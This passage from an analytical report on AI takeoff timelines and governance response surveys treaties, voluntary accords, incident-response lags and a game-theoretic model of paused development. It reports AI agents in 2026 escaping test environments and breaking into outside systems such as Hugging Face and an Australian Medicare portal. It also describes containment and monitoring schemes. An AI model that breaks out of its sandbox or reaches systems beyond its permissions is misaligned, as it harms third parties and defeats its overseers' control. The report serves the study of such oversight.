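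Their next agreement came 18 months later, in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, they set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American and Chinese announcements are almost identical on this point, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The main difference is that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

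US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries were still establishing the channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably assign technical staff.

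Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

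Three years after the first talks, the two governments have made broad promises about nuclear and military uses and have started but not finished setting up a channel for warnings. They have not agreed to limit the training of AI models or to inspect each other's data centres.

In the United States, the main agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which each company promises to monitor its models, keep an internal team to verify that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no government agency to supervise it. The accord also does not specify who the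 auditors would be or exactly what they would test.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have board committees review compliance.

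These are the same kinds of checks that Sarbanes-Oxley required for company accounts. American companies began auditing their internal controls under that law 35 months after Enron failed, while AI companies plan to have standards in place four months after signing the accord. The AI companies can move this fast because their rules are voluntary, which also means they can abandon them.

A federal Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. If they do apply, that would save the time needed to pass a new law, though courts would still have to settle disputes.

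### What would fit into a takeoff

The next table compares these precedents with intervals of 1, 1.5, 3 and 10 years, which span most of the forecasts described earlier. It assumes that governments recognise the takeoff on its first day and then move as fast as they did in each precedent.

| Modelled interval | What would be finished in time | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Emergency law like the 2008 rescue; passage of a law like Sarbanes-Oxley; signature of a treaty like New START or the Montreal Protocol | Entry into force of any of the six treaties |
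| 1.5 years | The same | The same; New START entered into force after 21 months |
| 3 years | New START with working inspections; Montreal Protocol in force; signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; passage of Dodd-Frank; audits under Sarbanes-Oxley | EU AI Act in force; a compliance procedure for the Montreal Protocol |
| 10 years | All the laws in full; Partial Test Ban Treaty; inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signature of the Chemical Weapons Convention; entry into force of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |

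Governments couldn't finish any further step in the extra six months between the first two rows, but they would have some slack. If officials needed three months to recognise the takeoff, a treaty on New START's schedule would be signed in month 14, too late for a one-year takeoff but in time for an 18-month one.

Signing in month 14 might still help if the signatories stopped at once. In Gan's version of an 18-month takeoff, capability in month 14 is not quite halfway from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, and it covers the second half in about the last three months. But inspections would begin only in month 26, eight months after the takeoff ended, so each side would have to trust the other through the most dangerous part. If the point of no return came before month 14, even the signature would be too late.

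In a three-year takeoff, two governments could reach a verified agreement if they already had something like START to build on. Without that, the closest comparison is START itself, which took nine years to sign. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for most of the measures here, but it is at the long end of current forecasts.

### Whether a visible threat would speed things up

Optimists expect governments to move much faster once they can see the danger. Four years of test ban talks had failed before the Cuban missile crisis, but governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten months after it. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before researchers had settled what caused the hole.

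AI may already provide an example. According to the Los Angeles Times, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing and prompted them to discuss reviving the talks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI diplomacy until then. The leaders agreed on a dialogue about a month after the model's debut and set it up four months after that.

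Leaders can also halt an activity without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in late 1958, as their talks began. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. An informal halt like this could begin within days during a takeoff, but each side would have to believe that the other had stopped.

The alarm over Mythos has so far led to talks and a plan for a hotline. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and China objected.

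Even if leaders were ready to sign a treaty tomorrow, inspectors would need equipment to check compliance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its organisation has been building the monitoring network since 1997. In 2025, about 30 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were still unfinished. Fear of a takeoff might bring more money and staff, but designing, manufacturing and installing devices that both sides trust would still take time.

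For AI, the slowest step could be changing the chips. Some proposals would build a device into each chip to record or limit what it computes. Designers would first have to develop and test the device, and new factories, if needed, would add about two years on GATE's estimates. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, older chips would provide only about 6% of the total two years after the new chips began shipping. But those older chips would still have all the computing power that existed at the start, which is enough to train today's most advanced models.

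*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore recommends building the means to halt AI development before governments decide whether to use them. Governments that hadn't prepared could still use satellite images, electricity records and inspections to find the large data centres and perhaps to tell whether they were running. With only these sources, they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were serving customers or training a new model.

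## How quickly companies and governments responded to AI incidents

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems without permission, and people had to notice, decide what to do and do it. Incidents like these are the only direct observations of how long that takes. None of the treaties or laws in the last section dealt with an AI system that was misbehaving at the time.

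| Case | Event | Company identified it | Company told outsiders | Event to identification | Identification to telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 21–30 July | 30 July | About 3 to 4 months | 9 days at most |
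| Google's incident | May | No public date | September | 3 to 5 months in all | |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | Minutes, by one account | 5 days |

In the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before the company knew that anything was wrong.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July it disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

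OpenAI was slower, although it had an earlier clue. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk the company gave on 5 August. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in OpenAI's internal software. Staff revoked the compromised credentials and fixed the flaw, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI identified the wider attack on its own systems on 19 July, 15 days after the outage. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruders had used them, and OpenAI then realised that it was investigating the same incident.

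The detection lag depends on which event it is measured from. Agents in OpenAI's training first gained indirect access to the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the company identified the attack. Measured from that date, the lag is six times as long as it is from the breach.

OpenAI published quickly once it had traced the breach. OpenAI (2026) announced preliminary findings on 21 July, while it was still investigating, and added updates a week later. A full technical report followed on 26 August, 37 days after the company had traced the breach. METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

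### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to disclose the Australian incident, which nobody outside the company had noticed. An agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI found this in August, while reviewing past training and test runs because of the Hugging Face breach, and then waited about four weeks to tell the government.

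OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had shared preliminary findings in July, when Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

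The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to describe what officials did after OpenAI's email.

| September, Australian time | Step | Time since the email |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI's email reaches an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 0 |
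| 11th, 2.12 p.m. | Staff read it during a daily check | 36 hours |
| 14th | They begin testing whether the flaw is real | 4 days |
| 15th, 6 p.m. | They have confirmed the flaw and take the portal offline | Under 6 days |
| 16th | The national signals intelligence agency contacts OpenAI | 6 days |
| 19th | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 9 days |
| 24th | The government announces it | 14 days |

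Officials switched the portal off the day they confirmed the flaw. An unread email, a weekend and checking for the flaw took up most of the six days before that. In November, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. By that measure, the 36 hours the email sat unread were too long on their own.

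Staff had rated the incident as low impact because they had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal records, so they had less reason to hurry than in a real emergency. The government's first formal notice was the email, although a faster channel existed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before it arrived.

By 18 September, OpenAI had promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Its Medicare notice would have missed both deadlines.

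### Anthropic, Google and later cases

After OpenAI's breach became public, Anthropic audited 141,006 test runs, according to The Next Web, and on 30 July it disclosed the incidents it had found, which went back to April. The audit took nine days at most, so the company could probably have found the earliest cases months sooner if it had looked. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

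By early September, manual audits had found some of the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and outside researchers had found others, but automated detection had found none, according to The Next Web. This matters for a takeoff because an audit happens only when somebody has a reason to order one. Hugging Face's disclosure prompted these audits, so a single victim with good security staff helped uncover incidents at two companies.

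Later incidents became public sooner. On 20 October, agents being tested by the research company Trajectory Labs targeted Epoch AI's website, and the press reported it 27 days later, on 16 November. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) adds that Epoch AI noticed the activity itself but couldn't confirm which AI model was behind it. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another event from a few weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In that case, the agent never carried out the action it had prepared.

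### How the pauses began and ended

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then approved the remaining work one job at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI publicly disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), 29 days after it traced the breach.

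The pause covered only part of OpenAI's research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

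OpenAI also acted on a suspicion. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the model's development. It confirmed the suspicion 25 days later, so waiting for confirmation would have delayed the response by most of a month. However, the company was following a rule it had written in 2023 and needed nobody else's agreement.

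Under the new monitoring rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

On 20 September, another agent escaped its test environment during a training run. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit in which the state alleges that OpenAI's system detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this claim, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the automatic stop failed. If the account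 is right, staff took about four times as long as the rule allowed. They were still much faster than in July, when identifying an attack took days.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after a pause of 11 days by its own count, which puts the start on 20 September (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement). However, AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer. That would make the wider pause six days long. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the rest of the training later.

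During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI told the public on 23 October, 22 days after training restarted.

OpenAI had also ended the two-week pause after judging its own repairs good enough. The escape on 20 September came 23 days after it restarted its largest run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the earlier upgrades had been insufficient. Outside checks might have helped, but they came late. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes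 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What governments did

OpenAI decided when both pauses started and ended. Governments mostly asked questions, investigated and began drafting rules. A group of US state attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August, two weeks after it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. An official told Axios that the White House learned of the delay to Astra because OpenAI volunteered the information.

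California filed its lawsuit on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The state is seeking fines and a court order forcing the company to change how it tests models. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that all the large developers share, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

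Australia went further towards new rules. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation when it announced the breach on 24 September. By 10 November, 47 days later, the government had received a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including mandatory reporting of incidents within a set time and a new regulator that can penalise companies.

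None of this is in force yet. The review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government expects to issue national standards by the end of 2026 on how companies must notify it, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Police have not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody has formally reported a crime (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

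### The same lags in a takeoff

In the worked example, institutions needed 13 months to respond, including three to detect the takeoff. Australia's 84-day wait was close to those three months, but the later steps were much faster than in the example because the remedy was to switch something off. Officials took the portal down within six days of the email, and OpenAI halted the September run on the day it went wrong. A response that requires only one company to stop its own models might therefore take about three months, nearly all of it spent detecting the problem.

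A response that needs a new law still takes about as long as the example assumes. If Australia passes its legislation in 2027, that will be six and a half to eighteen and a half months after the breach, and the regulator will then need time to start work.

Delays of this length would matter more during a takeoff. If software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, it becomes about 1.5 times as efficient in 84 days. At ten times that pace, it would become about 70 times as efficient in the same period. Even the nine days OpenAI needed to trace the Hugging Face breach would then bring as much progress as three months do today.

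People might react faster in a takeoff. OpenAI took days to identify an attack in July but only minutes to identify one in September, and a system that threatened lives would get more attention than a statistics portal. An 11-day pause is easier for a company to accept than one with no end date, so these cases are better evidence of how fast a company can stop than of how long it would be willing to stay stopped.

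The record also looks better than it should because it includes only incidents that somebody found, and because the companies chose most of what they disclosed and when. Undiscovered incidents have no measured lag. If California's figures are right, the public has heard about at most a third of OpenAI's cases. An average would mean little with so few cases, most of them from one company and all of them involving computer security.

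A breach is also easier to notice than the start of a takeoff. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems, but there would be no victim to notice a company's research speeding up. The agents were also simple to stop because they depended on OpenAI's chips and weren't superhuman. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure. If they did, halting a training run would no longer be enough, however quickly the company ordered it.

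## What an agreed slowdown does to the window

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks and bound only one company. Governments could try to slow the whole takeoff by agreement. The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario, also called Plan A, that is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, and decisive action by the American and Chinese governments could delay it to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

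### What each phase of Plan A is for

| Date | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides audit. | Each country can tell whether the other is training a forbidden model. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. | People get the benefits of better AI without a race. |
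| 2035 | Development pauses at about the level of top human experts. | These AIs work on alignment, meaning how to make stronger AIs pursue the aims people intend. |
| 2040 | Development restarts. | Governments hand some powers to AIs that researchers have come to trust, and superintelligence follows. |

The plan starts with chips because they are easier to control than ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

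The equipment for monitoring what happens inside the data centres doesn't exist yet and would take one to two years to get ready. If work on it began only when the governments signed in 2029, it would be ready in 2030 or 2031, about when superintelligence would have arrived without a deal. Unless somebody built the equipment beforehand, the two countries would have to rely on only cruder inspections during the slowdown.

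During the 2035 pause, safety depends mainly on containment. Companies would keep the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, thinks this could hold AIs at the level of top experts but not a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before superintelligence. But by then AI has passed the SAR milestone, after which people may no longer be able to check its research. Plan A therefore adds five years to the usable window only if containment works.

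The plan predicts that the agreement will break down over time, so it doesn't aim for a longer delay. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also secretly train a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, though by the plan's estimate this would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous AI on hardware too small to find.

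### Objections to the plan

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that limits on giant data centres would fail much sooner, because researchers could find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, especially since Plan A requires them to share their ideas openly. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and penalties for spreading advances. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to such restrictions if the political will appeared. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments secretly held such an algorithm, each could run superintelligences without the other knowing.

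This objection is more serious if a sudden leap in efficiency is likely. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that new designs that need far less computing power than the leading models have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason for them to become more common. But the plan holds back algorithmic progress while the stock of chips grows, so if a leap did come, the new design would have far more hardware to run on.

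One commenter therefore preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms and might by themselves provide 15 to 30 years. Others favoured stopping for more than 25 years, an option the authors call Plan S. The authors replied that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. Some supporters of a long stop hope that people could use the time to raise human intelligence, but the author who replied to them doubted that this could reach the whole population in less than about 30 years.

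A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found the politics less plausible than the technology. The reader argued that politicians may not see AI and China as one problem, and that a government might take over the AI companies if the public is angry at them. Plan A leaves the companies in private hands. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group also denied that the plan would impose one approach to alignment on every company, and said its aim was a peaceful world with many centres of power.

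### Why the early months matter most

Plan A describes an agreement but doesn't test whether the two countries would keep it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to do so with a model whose main equation is:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is AI capability, on a scale from 0 at AC to 1 at TED-AI. K is the company's stock of chips, which doubles every six months. x is the share of those chips used for research, which is half at full speed. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so four times as many research chips make progress twice as fast. φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold between AC and TED-AI.

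Gan fits the equation to an 18-month takeoff, a length he takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Over that period, the stock of chips grows eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Better AI speeds up research by a further factor of ten, so progress at the end is about 28 times as fast as at the start. Solving the equation gives the date at which AI reaches each point on the scale.

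| Share of the way from AC to TED-AI | Month reached | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0 | 11.0 months |
| 50% | 15.1 | 4.1 months |
| 75% | 17.0 | 1.9 months |
| 100% | 18.0 | 1.0 month |

An institution that needs 13 months to respond has to start by month 5, when AI has covered only about 8% of the distance and there is still little to see. If it waits until AI has covered a quarter of the distance, it has seven months left. If it waits until the halfway point, it has three.

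Almost all the extra time in a longer takeoff would fall at the beginning, where it helps only people who have already started preparing. Under the same equation, AI in a 36-month takeoff reaches the halfway point in month 32 and covers the second half in about four months.

The exact timing depends on Gan's assumptions, including a tenfold rise in research productivity. Without that rise, the second half of an 18-month takeoff would last almost seven months. The capability scale also has no natural unit, so "halfway" has no meaning outside the model. The general pattern is more reliable, because any takeoff in which better AI speeds up research will be slow at first and fast at the end.

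### How the response window shrinks

Suppose two countries agree to pause and one secretly keeps going. Gan defines the response window as the time the other country has to find out before it is too late to restart and stay ahead:

response window = time the cheater needs to catch up − time needed to restart

In his main example, the cheater starts six months behind and progresses both through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 10.6% of the gap every month and accounts for 81% of the cheater's progress at the start. Once the leader stops, the cheater has less and less to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to make up the six-month lead.

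That time shrinks during the pause even if neither country's AI improves. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power to make the same progress.

| Month in which cheating starts | Time to catch up | Response window if restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 6.61 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 3.74 months |

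If the leader could restart at once, inspectors who reliably discover a breach within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12. An agreement with a fixed inspection schedule therefore gets weaker every month, and negotiators would have to require faster inspections for the later years. By the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's, Gan's equation would give a catch-up time of about one month.

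Two features of Plan A change this result. Both countries raise their capability ceilings together, so a cheater might have no gap to close. Gan treats equal rivals separately, asking how far ahead a cheater must get before its lead is decisive. But Plan A also puts all new chips under joint control. Gan's window shrinks because the secret project's computing power grows. If the project had only the chips it hid at the start, the window would shrink only through better algorithms. A country could still seize the audited data centres on its territory, but the other side would notice. Control over new chips may therefore preserve the window better than a large lead would.

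The harm from being overtaken is also uncertain. In Gan's example, a country that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. A short response window is dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance if the cheater could use it before either side reached TED-AI.

### How long an agreement would be worth keeping

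Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. He gives each country a payoff for every outcome, and the highest goes to a country that cheats without being stopped.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if:

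1.0 + (chance of escaping detection) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5

The chance of escaping must be at most 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68%, so inspectors need at least a 32% chance of finding the breach within the response window. For random inspections, that works out as:

findings needed per month = 0.383 ÷ response window

At the start, when the window is 12 months, inspectors must be able to find a breach at a rate of 0.032 a month. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 for each unit of the monthly rate, so monitoring is worthwhile only up to a rate of 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month. Monitoring at that rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. In Gan's example, the window falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then outweighs the gain from pausing.

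| Case | Window needed | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | Catch-up time of 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

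In Gan's simulation, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applied to the 10% risk he assumes when both countries pause, this cut raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country would give up more to keep the agreement. In the half-cost case, the remaining pause becomes shorter than the catch-up time at month 31.8, so the scheduled restart arrives before a cheater could get ahead.

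More evenly matched rivals would have less time. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would never be worth its cost unless monitoring got cheaper. If the two were also equal in capability, a breach would have to open a decisive lead. If such a lead required the gains from the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the agreement would last until month 12.4, but if six months of gains were enough, it would never start.

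These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to a country's survival and to control over the future. The risks in the game, such as 40% if both sides race, are also lower than those in his takeoff simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the simulation's risks, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the other side cheat. Its threat to respond would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, and the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement would barely last beyond the first day.

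Deterrence is also a weak guarantee. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either country would pay in the main example.

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint that takes its takeoff length, the follower's lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent support for those estimates. He used Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all the output. The results are useful for showing which changes lengthen an agreement, such as cheaper monitoring and faster restarts, but negotiators can't use them to predict whether a real pause would hold for 10 months or 10 years.

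### What happens when the pause ends

Growing stocks of chips also shorten the takeoff that follows a pause. If both countries stop at AC and later return to full speed, Gan's equation gives these intervals between the restart and TED-AI.

| Length of the pause | Takeoff after the restart | Total delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
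| 60 months | About 1 month | About 43 months |

After a one-year pause, the time between the restart and TED-AI would no longer be long enough for a 13-month response, so an institution would have to use the pause to prepare. Under Plan A, the pause comes later, at the level of top experts, so these figures don't apply directly. But a restart with a large stock of unused computing power would raise the same problem.

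A government could avoid this by limiting how many chips companies use for research after the restart. In the example, the number of chips quadruples in a year, so a company could repeat its original development path with one eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers.

### When delay lowers the risk

More time is useful only if people use it to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the risk of having an AI of a given capability in use, so it grows every month. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable AI, and depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which increases the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, while safety research lowers both.

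For a short pause after which development resumes at its old pace, Gan gives the benefit of a month's delay as:

benefit = (safety knowledge that a month of research adds × risk still ahead) − risk of standing still

At the start of the takeoff, the remaining risk on his scale is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of research adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, which removes about 8.3% of all later risk. Pausing for that month adds only 0.002 of risk, so by the formula the pause lowers the total by about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the current AI becomes more dangerous and less risk remains ahead, and it turns negative in month 15.9. AI reaches the halfway point in month 15.1, so a government that waited until then would have less than a month to start a helpful pause. If the company moved its research chips to safety work during the pause, the deadline for starting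 it would be month 16.7.

Safety research might also be less productive than Gan assumes. If it achieved nothing, fixed limits that stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because AI would spend longer at every dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, but only because the larger stock of chips would later move AI through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step riskier, and the faster pace would leave people less time to react at those levels.

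Plan A pauses late so that expert-level AIs can do the safety research. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the very start if knowledge gained early still protects later models. Waiting until month 9.2 is better if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start, which is a small gain for giving up the earlier protection.

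Regulators could also cap the monthly risk directly. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit of about 1% per company, and Gan asks whether a government could enforce a similar limit while delaying each milestone by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't catch up. In his example, the final AI is 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the danger must be halved about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with the fastest possible safety research, or about 17 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits in the 30 months available.

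He finds a policy that works at 69%. The company uses every chip for safety research in the first year, then repeats its normal development path with an eighth of its chips and uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government can't tell whether it is above or below these thresholds.

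A cap that only the leading country adopts could increase the combined risk. In the agreement paper, such a cap cuts the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but the rival keeps racing and catches up when both systems are at their most dangerous, so the combined risk rises from 80% to 97%.

An agreement between the two countries avoids that, but how much it helps depends on whether the first to reach TED-AI can end the danger from the other's AI. A 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk if it can and a 79% risk if it can't.

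Gan's calculations also assume that companies obey the rules and that inspectors can tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project considers that distinction hard to police. If a company could pass off capability research as safety work, it could continue that research in an audited data centre, and inspectors would miss the breach even if they counted every chip.

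## Preparing before the window opens

Plan A needs monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to get ready, and Gan's agreement needs inspectors who can start work on its first day. If governments begin these jobs only once a takeoff is under way, they will use up part of the time they have to intervene. Officials can also avoid months of deliberation by agreeing in advance what will count as a reason to act and what they will then do.

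### Which parts of the response can move

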